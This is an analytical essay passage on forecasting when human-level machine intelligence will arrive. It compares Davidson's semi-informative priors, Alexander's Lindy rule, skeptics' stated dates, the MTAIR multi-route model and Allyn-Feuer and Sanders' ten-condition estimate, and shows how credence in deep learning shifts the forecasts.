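A forecaster can avoid choosing past advances by asking how long researchers have been trying to build AGI. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) imagines someone isolated since 1956, when AI research began. Each year this person hears how many researchers there are and how much computing power they use, but the only thing they hear about AI's abilities is that AGI does not yet exist. AGI here means programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. This is close to HLMI without the physical work.

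Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* describes the model as a series of yearly attempts with a constant but unknown chance of success. Each failure is evidence that this chance is low. If someone in 1956 would have given the first year of research a 1 in *N* chance of success, and *n* years have since failed, the chance of waiting more than *x* further years is, with Davidson's preferred settings,

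(*N* + *n* − 1) / (*N* + *n* − 1 + *x*).

This is Alexander's formula with *a* equal to *N* + *n* − 1. Davidson first tries Laplace's rule of succession, an 18th-century method for estimating an unknown chance, which sets *N* at 2. After 64 failed years, *a* is 65, and AGI has a 20% chance of arriving between 2020 and 2036. Davidson rejects this result because the same setting implies that AGI had a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91% chance in the first ten, which is too high for such an ambitious project.

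To find a better value of *N*, Davidson looks at how long other ambitious projects took. In one group of eleven scientific and technological achievements, the median was 75 years. Davidson settles on values of *N* between 100 and 1,000, with 300 as the central estimate. The central estimate makes *a* equal to 363 and lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 to 4%.

Counting calendar years does not account for how fast the field has grown. In another version, each attempt is a 1% increase in the total years researchers have spent on AI. Davidson estimates from the growth in published papers that this total rises by about 11% a year, compared with 4.3% typical of American research. This means more attempts each year, which raises the chance of AGI by 2036 to 8%, with a range of 2% to 15%. If serious attempts began only in 2000, when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable,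 the top of the range is 25%.

Davidson gets a higher central estimate, 15%, by counting increases in training compute as attempts. This version assumes that larger training runs bring AGI closer, so someone who thinks deep learning is not enough has less reason to use it.

The researcher-based figures are as of 2020 and need updating. If Davidson's growth rates have continued and AGI has not arrived by 2026, the central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 8% to about 5%, the range becomes 1% to 9%, and the 25% figure falls to about 16%. By contrast, Alexander's rule gives a 53% chance of an idea as large as the transformer by 2036, and a 38% chance of one as large as deep learning.

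Most of this difference comes from how much progress toward AGI each method assumes has already been made. Davidson's imaginary person doesn't know that computers can now write software and solve research-level mathematics problems. Alexander assumes that one more large idea, added to what developers already have, would be enough. A skeptic who thinks LLMs have brought HLMI hardly any closer should use figures like Davidson's, while one who thinks LLMs lack only lasting memory, for example, should use figures closer to Alexander's.

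Davidson also tried a version in which researchers must complete several steps in order. It gives a much lower chance of AGI in the first decades of research, but after about 50 years its yearly chances are within a factor of two of the simple model's. The imaginary person does not know how many steps remain, and for all they know there is only one. A skeptic who can name three missing ideas knows more, and so should expect a longer wait.

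A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* objected to the method itself, arguing that it makes no sense to speak of a clear-cut "first trial" at building AGI, and called the model useless. This criticism has some force, because the result depends most on the chance of success in the first year, and Davidson admits that choosing this number is highly subjective. But anyone who is sure that a new idea is decades away also needs a view on how hard AGI is, and Davidson at least makes his view explicit.

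A comment on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* argues for much earlier dates. Far more people take an interest in AI forecasts now than in 1956. If their number grows exponentially until AGI arrives, half of everyone who ever wonders about the date will do so within the last doubling. At Davidson's growth rate of 11% a year, a doubling takes 6.6 years, which would put the median around 2033. But people could have used the same argument at any earlier time. In 1980, they would also have concluded that AGI was probably one doubling away.

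### Whether ideas get harder to find

If researchers find the easy ideas first, each new one should take longer. Alexander replies that fields also gain researchers over time, and that the two effects roughly cancel out. AI research has grown unusually fast, and AI systems are starting to contribute to it, so he expects the next idea to come sooner than the Lindy rule predicts.

Davidson's method of counting researchers only partly supports this. If each 1% increase in total research effort counts as one attempt, a field growing by 11% a year must keep growing at that rate just to make the same number of attempts each year. The next idea will arrive sooner than past ones did only if research effort grows faster than before, as it might if AI systems can do the work of researchers.

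Growth in the number of researchers could also slow down. If deep learning stalled, investors would probably lose some enthusiasm, and companies might stop hiring. If the number of researchers kept growing at 11% a year, total research effort would increase by 1% about 105 times in ten years. This would happen about 72 times if the number stopped growing, and about 42 times if half of the researchers left. A stall that made a new idea necessary could therefore also delay it, though even losing half of the researchers would not bring the search close to a halt.

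In an online discussion, someone objected to Byrnes's view by saying that past AI winters, periods when funding and interest collapsed, had lasted as long as 30 years. By the usual dates, the two main winters were in the 1970s and around 1990, and each lasted less than a decade. Byrnes agreed that continued progress isn't guaranteed, but replied that it doesn't have to be, since people prepare for many dangers that may never arrive. This is a good reason to prepare for an early date, but it doesn't make a long stall less likely.

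### From an idea to a working system

Five years passed between the invention of the transformer and ChatGPT. Adding the same five years to Alexander's dates would move the median from 2035 to 2040 if the new idea is as large as the transformer, and from 2042 to 2047 if it is as large as deep learning.

Alexander expects the delay to be much shorter next time. He thinks developers spent most of those five years scaling up, and they have already built the data centers. If somebody has the right idea in 2030, any leading company willing to bet on it could quickly use enough computing power to train a model the size of a human brain.

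Researchers had backpropagation and networks of many layers by the late 1980s, but deep learning did not take over image recognition until 2012, when fast graphics chips and large collections of labeled photographs were available. A new idea could be put to use sooner if the hardware it needs already exists.

This works best if the new method can use the same hardware. The transformer spread quickly partly because its calculations can run in parallel, which suits graphics chips. A method that had to do most of its calculations one after another could run poorly on those chips, and a company might need years to design and manufacture better ones. Engineers would also have to learn how to train large models with the new method.

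Byrnes expects an even shorter delay than Alexander. He thinks a new method will produce superintelligence zero to two years after it first looks clearly relevant to AGI. He argues that the brain's learning algorithm is fairly simple and needs little computing power, so a system that can reach human level should soon pass it. But this argument depends on a theory of the brain that many researchers reject, and new technologies usually work badly at first and improve gradually.

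None of these estimates includes the further delay before machines can do every physical task at a competitive cost, as HLMI requires.

### A replacement within months

Alexander argues at the end of the essay that companies have little reason to risk money on a new paradigm while larger LLMs keep getting better. He then makes the bolder claim that if LLMs stopped improving, companies would spend a few months trying the alternatives they already know about, one would work, and progress would continue at the old pace from where it stopped. If he is right, forecasters can extend the trend in LLMs whether or not LLMs are enough.

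The best recent example is from late 2024, when news reports said that larger models trained on more text were improving less than developers had hoped. OpenAI had already released its first model trained to reason at length, other companies soon had similar ones, and progress hardly paused. But the new models were still LLMs, so the example doesn't show that companies can replace a method as quickly as they can improve it.

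An earlier case suggests the opposite. The market for expert systems, programs that followed rules written by human specialists, collapsed in the late 1980s. Neural networks were a known alternative that people tried, but they took more than twenty years to become the leading approach. A company may therefore already know the right idea and still be unable to make it work.

Suppose LLMs stop improving in 2030, when the transformer will be 13 years old. The Lindy rule then gives only about a 4% chance of another idea as big as the transformer within six months. The search for new ideas would have to be 26 times as fast as the rule assumes to raise that chance to 50%. If we instead assume one advance every 4.7 years, the search would have to be about 6.5 times as fast.

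The number of people looking for a new idea could conceivably grow sixfold, since most researchers at the leading companies now work on improving LLMs and could switch. A 26-fold increase is much harder to believe. Six times as many people probably wouldn't find an idea six times as fast, because many of them would try the same things.

LeCun, François Chollet and Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, have each founded a company to pursue ideas beyond scaling LLMs. They have not yet produced a replacement, which is mild evidence that no easy one exists, though they have had only a few years and much less computing power than the largest companies. A wait of a few months seems possible if the missing idea is small, but several years seems more likely if it is as large as the transformer.

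### The dates skeptics give

Prominent skeptics of LLMs rarely expect the long wait that follows from the four-step argument. The table lists estimates from seven people who think AGI needs more than larger LLMs. Chollet, Sutskever and Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave theirs in conversations with Dwarkesh Patel. Karpathy, the mildest skeptic of the seven, considers the remaining problems difficult but solvable.

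| Skeptic | Year of estimate | Expected date or wait | Milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | 2024 | Several years, if not a decade | Human-level AI |
| Chollet | 2025 | About five years | AI that learns new skills as efficiently as people do |
| Karpathy | 2025 | About a decade | Any economically valuable task at human level, in practice mostly desk work |
| Sutskever | 2025 | 5 to 20 years | AI that learns as well as a person and then becomes superhuman |
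| Byrnes | 2025 | Probably 5 to 25 years | AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field |
| Sutton | 2010s | 25% chance by 2030, 50% by 2040 | Human-level AI |
| Marcus | 2022 | Not by the end of 2029 | Three of five tests, one of which is cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen |

Marcus's entry comes from a $100,000 bet he offered Elon Musk. It only rules out dates before 2030, so it is compatible with AGI in 2031 or in 2100. Everyone else in the table thinks their milestone could arrive in the 2030s or earlier. The midpoint of Byrnes's range is 2040 and Sutskever's is around 2038. Both are about ten years earlier than the median expert's date in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, although Byrnes's milestone is harder to reach than the survey's.

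These people do not represent everyone who doubts deep learning. Those who founded companies to find a new method probably would not have done so if they expected the search to take fifty years. Someone who doubts LLMs and thinks AGI is a century away has less reason to work on it or give interviews about it. But the Cybernews poll suggests that less famous researchers also doubt current methods and still expect AGI early.

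Most of the estimates are also at least a year old. By 2025, Chollet had cut his estimate from ten years to five, and that was before AI systems did well on ARC-AGI-3. The same people might give later dates for HLMI, because most of their milestones leave out physical work or include little about cost.

Skeptics who expect a long wait have a reasonable argument. Many people began to expect AGI soon only because LLMs improved so quickly. If LLMs turn out to be a dead end, these people should push their expected date later, towards what they believed before. They need not go all the way back, because the computing power, money and trained researchers that LLMs attracted would remain, at least for a while.

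## How far a forecast moves when the assumption changes

Someone who becomes more confident that deep learning is enough for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will usually expect HLMI sooner. How much sooner depends on the gap between the date they would forecast if deep learning is enough and the date they would forecast if it isn't.

The earlier formula for HLMI by 2042 works for any wait of *t* years. If *p* is the credence in the sufficiency assumption, and *A*(*t*) and *B*(*t*) are the chances of HLMI within *t* years if it is true and if it is false, the overall chance is

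P(HLMI by *t*) = *p*·*A*(*t*) + (1 − *p*)·*B*(*t*).

If *p* rises by an amount *d* and the conditional forecasts stay the same, the overall chance rises by

*d* × [*A*(*t*) − *B*(*t*)].

The assumption therefore matters only for years when the two forecasts differ. A person who gives HLMI a 60% chance by 2050 in both cases should give it 60% whatever they think of deep learning.

Some experts may be in roughly that position. In their 2012–2013 poll, Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI, allowing several choices. Cognitive science got 47.9% and artificial neural networks 39.6%. The choices had no relevant correlation with the dates people gave. Perhaps respondents expected about the same wait by any route, or perhaps they picked a date without thinking much about methods. The poll is also weak evidence about the sufficiency assumption, since people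 can expect neural networks to contribute to HLMI without thinking them sufficient.

### An illustrative example

Suppose that, if deep learning is enough, the chance that HLMI has not arrived halves every five years. The chance that it arrives within *t* years of 2026 is then *A*(*t*) = 1 − 2^(−*t*/5), and the median arrival date is 2031. This is close to the dates that Sarma and colleagues attribute to people who think current designs are enough for AGI.

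For the case where deep learning is not enough, we assume the wait follows the Lindy rule that Scott Alexander applies to new paradigms, *B*(*t*) = *t*/(*t* + *a*), where *a* is the number of years people have already waited. Setting *a* = 16 counts the wait from the rise of deep learning in 2010. Setting *a* = 70 counts it from 1956, when AI research began, which suits someone who thinks the field has been missing the same idea since then.

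| Credence that deep learning is enough | Median, *a* = 16 | 90% chance, *a* = 16 | Median, *a* = 70 | 90% chance, *a* = 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5.9 years | 26 years | 6.7 years | 70 years |
| 50% | 8.0 years | 64 years | 13.3 years | 280 years |
| 20% | 11.8 years | 112 years | 42 years | 490 years |

With *a* = 16, going from 80% to 20%, almost a complete change of mind about deep learning, delays the median by only six years, from about 2032 to 2038. By comparison, the question format shifted forecasts in the AI Impacts surveys by 17 years, and changing the inputs to Cotra's model can shift its forecast by decades.

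With *a* = 70, the same change of mind delays the median by 35 years. Most of that delay occurs as credence falls below 50%. At a credence of 80%, the median can't be later than 7.1 years from now, even if HLMI is impossible without deep learning, because *A* is 62.5% by then and 80% of 62.5% is 50%. At 20%, deep learning can contribute at most 20 of the 50 percentage points needed to reach the median. At least 30 must come from *B*, which takes 42 years to contribute that many if *a* = 70. The wait for a new idea therefore affects the median much more for someone who doubts deep learning than for someone who is confident in it.

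The next table shows, for *a* = 16, what happens to the chance of HLMI when a person's credence rises from 50% to 80%.

| Within | *A* | *B* | Difference (points) | Rise in the overall chance (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 13% | 6% | 7 | 2 |
| 5 years | 50% | 24% | 26 | 8 |
| 10 years | 75% | 38% | 37 | 11 |
| 20 years | 94% | 56% | 38 | 11 |
| 50 years | >99% | 76% | 24 | 7 |
| 100 years | >99% | 86% | 14 | 4 |

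Changing the assumption has little effect on the forecast for next year, because HLMI is unlikely to arrive that soon in either case. The effect is largest for about 2042. It is small again by 2126, because researchers will probably have found a new idea by then.

### Why the tail moves more than the median

In the last row of the table, a 30-point rise in credence changes the chance of HLMI by only four points, but it moves the date by which HLMI is 90% likely from 64 years away to 26.

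The 90% date moves further than the median because the chance of HLMI grows so slowly in the tail. At a credence of 50% and with *a* = 16, the chance grows by almost four percentage points a year around the median, so a difference of four points moves the median by about a year. Around the 90% date it grows by about an eighth of a point a year, so the same difference moves that date by decades.

The 90% date also follows a simple rule. After 25 years, *A* has reached 97%, so nearly all the remaining chance of no HLMI belongs to the case where deep learning is not enough. That chance is about (1 − *p*) × *a*/(*a* + *t*), which falls to 10% when

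*t* = 10(1 − *p*)*a* − *a*.

Every ten points of doubt about deep learning therefore add *a* years to the 90% date. If *a* = 16, someone whose credence falls from 50% to 40% should move that date from 64 to 80 years away, but the median only from eight to nine. At a credence of 80% the rule gives too early a date, because *A* is still rising at that date. Two people whose medians are a year apart can disagree by decades about when HLMI will be almost certain.

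Bad news about deep learning can also delay the median by more than good news brings it forward. Sarma and colleagues expect the most informative evidence to come from training runs that cost $10 billion or more, particularly from whether the resulting models also improve at unfamiliar tasks. Someone with a credence of 50% might raise it to 80% if the models improve at these tasks and lower it to 20% if they don't. With *a* = 16, success would bring this person's median forward by two years and failure would delay it by four. With *a* = 70, success would bring it forward by less than seven years and failure would delay it by 29.

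Time passing without HLMI is also evidence that deep learning is not enough, because HLMI would be more likely to have arrived if it were. A person who started at 80% confidence that deep learning is enough should be down to 62% after ten years without HLMI, and to 36% after 20. This person's median was six years away in 2026 but would be eight years away in 2036. Sarma and colleagues mention a finding, based on limited data, that forecasters tend to put AGI 15 to 25 years ahead whenever they are asked. The example shows that a consistent forecaster's date can also keep receding, so this pattern need not be a sign of bias.

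All these figures are too early in one respect, because *B* includes the wait for an idea but not the time from the idea to HLMI. Adding five years to *B*, the time from the transformer to ChatGPT, raises the medians for *a* = 16 from 5.9, 8.0 and 11.8 years to 6.6, 10.2 and 15.8. The correction is largest for people who doubt deep learning, because they expect HLMI to need the idea.

### Seven routes instead of two cases

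The formula treats everything other than deep learning as a single alternative. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) describes a more detailed approach. The project maps the main disagreements about catastrophic risks from AI and how they connect, and has built software that can take people's probabilities as inputs. Davidmanheim (2021) introduced a preliminary version in *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)*.

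One part of the model estimates when HLMI will arrive, which the project defines as machines that can do, or quickly learn, almost all economically relevant information-processing tasks. This definition leaves out physical work, so it is an easier milestone than HLMI as Grace and colleagues define it.

Deep learning with ordinary improvements is one of seven routes in the model. The others are

- evolutionary algorithms, which improve programs by variation and selection,
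- hybrids of statistical and symbolic methods,
- designs based on cognitive science,
- simulation of a whole brain,
- neuromorphic AI, which copies the brain's low-level workings but not its overall structure,
- methods that nobody has proposed yet.

Most routes succeed once developers have both the hardware and the software they need, and HLMI arrives when the first route succeeds. If deep learning is not enough, *B* is the chance that at least one of the other six routes succeeds in time.

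*A* should include the other routes, because somebody might reach HLMI by another method even if deep learning would eventually have worked. In the example with *a* = 16, deep learning has a 75% chance of succeeding within ten years if it is enough, and the other routes have a 38% chance. If these chances are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 85%. Someone who estimated *A* only from trends in deep learning would put it ten points too low.

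The routes are probably not independent. If each of the seven had a 10% chance of success by 2040, the chance of HLMI by then would be 52% if they were independent, but only 10% if they all succeeded or failed together. The model includes some of these connections. In the model, for instance, several routes are more likely to work if small improvements in intelligence are easy to make near the human level.

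In this model, a skeptic has to say why deep learning would fail. One possible reason is that very few kinds of training data or environments lead a system to general intelligence. This would obstruct evolutionary algorithms too, so *B* should fall along with *p*. Another is that deep learning gets stuck at mediocre solutions that evolution would have escaped, which counts only against deep learning. Two people with the same low credence in deep learning can therefore need different forecasts for the case where it fails.

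The project suggests a rough way to estimate how long it will take for someone to propose a new method. AI researchers came up with about six plausible routes in the 65 years to 2021, which implies a 9% chance of a new one each year and a median wait of about seven and a half years. The project also considers allowing around 20 years for a new method to scale up, which changes the medians in the example with *a* = 16 to 7, 21 and 30 years. The median increases most, by about 18 years, for the person with a credence of 20%. At a credence of 50% it still increases by 13 years, because deep learning alone never quite brings the forecast to 50% and nothing else contributes for the first 20 years.

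Taking the earliest of several uncertain dates tends to produce a date that is too early. If a forecaster misjudges every route a little, the route that appears to succeed first is likely to be one they were too optimistic about. Within a route, the model uses the date when the last requirement is met, and the requirement that appears to come last is likely to be one the forecaster was too pessimistic about. According to the project, these two errors work in opposite directions, and it is not known which is larger.

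The project also combines the seven routes with two other methods, comparison with past technologies and extrapolation of automation and progress in AI. Neither depends directly on whether deep learning is enough. If the routes got a third of the weight, a change in the credence that deep learning is enough would move the combined forecast only a third as far as it moves the forecast from the routes alone.

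### Ten conditions in a row

A model that lists only requirements, with no alternative routes, can predict a date that is far too late. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) breaks its milestone into ten conditions and multiplies the probabilities. Ari Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK and Ted Sanders at OpenAI. They wrote the paper for a contest run by Open Philanthropy, whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at roughly 10% to 45%.

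They define transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work for less than $25 an hour, and it counts only if it is in use on a large scale by 2043. Each probability in the table assumes that the conditions above it hold.

| Condition | Chance | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGI systems can learn faster than people | 40% | 24% |
| Running them costs less than $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
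| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power expands massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.7% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 0.7% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 0.4% |
| A severe depression does not derail progress | 95% | 0.4% |

In this model, confidence in deep learning has little effect on the result. Even if both software conditions, inventing the algorithms and learning quickly, were certain to be met, the product would rise only to 1.7%. In the formula, *A* and *B* for 2043 are both close to zero, so they differ little.

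The cost condition lowers the overall probability most. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that the brain does the equivalent of 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, at least 100,000 times Cotra's central figure. They also think computers are about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than brains and will improve no more than a hundredfold in 15 years. Someone who accepted Cotra's figure would think this condition much more likely to be met. Raising its probability from 16% to 80% would raise the overall probability to 2%.

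The number is low partly because the milestone is demanding. HLMI, by contrast, only has to be feasible, and the survey forecasts set major disruptions aside. The first four conditions alone, which concern what machines can do and at what price, give about 2.3%. That is still far below the estimates of the researchers Grace and colleagues surveyed later the same year, who gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047.

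Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that a framework like theirs is "almost fated to produce low odds". The probabilities of the ten conditions would need to average about 93% for their product to reach 50%. But if all ten conditions are necessary and the probabilities are right, the low result is correct. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say the product can be wrong if it ignores dependence between the conditions or leaves out other routes.

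#### Conditions that succeed together

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if each one is estimated assuming the earlier conditions are met. This is hard because people tend to judge each condition separately, and one cause can lead to several being met.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI becomes very good at research. If it does, each of five technical conditions has a 90% chance; if it doesn't, each has 40%. Someone who considered each condition separately would correctly give it 55%, and would get 5% by multiplying five of these. The correct answer is

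0.3 × 0.9⁵ + 0.7 × 0.4⁵ ≈ 18%,

which is more than three times as high. The calculation has the same form as the formula for *p*, with the common cause in place of the sufficiency assumption. The error disappears if the forecaster splits the forecast by the common cause before multiplying.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that their probabilities already take earlier successes into account. They assume that a world on its way to transformative AGI would build chip factories and power plants far faster than today and would already have very cheap and efficient chips, so their 46% for production is well above what they would otherwise give it. They also argue that earlier successes can lower the result by making later conditions harder to meet. Governments would be more likely to regulate AGI once it existed, and a rival state might go to war rather than lose its economic and military position.

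This defense is reasonable, and the estimate can't be dismissed just because the conditions are related. But the defense doesn't show that the adjustments are large enough. For example, all the conditions have the same deadline. If researchers find the algorithms in 2028, developers have 15 years to train systems, cut costs and build factories, but they have only two years if the algorithms arrive in 2041. If AGI systems have also had time to learn most human jobs by 2043, the algorithms probably came early, which should raise the chance of meeting each later condition on time. Few people could make that adjustment accurately by intuition, let alone repeat it for ten conditions.

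Meeting one condition can also make another easier to meet. Algorithms that needed far less computing power than the brain would reduce both the cost per hour and the number of chips required. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allow for this by giving an 80% chance that AGI needs between a ten-thousandth and ten thousand times as much computing power as the brain. They say that production would be easy if AGI needed about 100,000 silicon wafers and nearly impossible if it needed a billion. But if running an AGI system costs less than $25 an hour, as the third condition requires, the computing power it needs is probably near the low end of their range, so the 46% estimate for production may still be too low.

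#### Routes that the product leaves out

Multiplying the probabilities of the ten conditions gives the chance of success by one route, which is only a lower limit if other routes exist. A second, independent route with a 10% chance would raise the total from 0.4% to 10.4%. Omitting that route would distort the forecast far more than a moderate error in the probability of any one condition.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they avoided this by keeping the conditions general. They don't specify an algorithm or a training method, and they admit to only one strong technical claim, that transformative AGI by 2043 would run on semiconductor chips. Most of the seven routes in the MTAIR model would fit their conditions.

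However, their second condition is more restrictive than it sounds. They doubt that AGI systems can learn every job quickly, because much human skill, such as driving, comes from acting in the real world and seeing what happens. But AI systems might learn to do AI research first, since they can practice that largely on computers, and then find better ways to learn everything else. Similarly, in one of the two successful scenarios in their appendix, AI speeds up research, makes itself more efficient and then builds robots. It is hard to tell whether this path gets enough weight in the ten numbers, since no condition represents it separately.

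In the same appendix, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue that 0.4% is less extreme than it seems. They list 20 scenarios without transformative AGI and two with it, which would suggest a starting estimate of about 9%, much as a person might start from 5% for one face of an unfamiliar 20-sided die. They concede that a list of 20 successes and two failures would suggest 91%. The number of ways someone can describe failure is weak evidence of its probability.

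They are not skeptical about AGI in general, and think the transformative kind is rather likely by 2100. Their claim is that it almost certainly won't arrive by 2043, and they consider even 3% hard to justify. One can test this by applying the formula to the framework itself. A reader who is 90% sure that the ten conditions and their probabilities are right, and who would otherwise give transformative AGI a 40% chance by 2043, should put the overall chance at

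0.9 × 0.4% + 0.1 × 40% ≈ 4.4%.

This is eleven times the published figure, and nearly all of it comes from the 10% chance that the framework is wrong.
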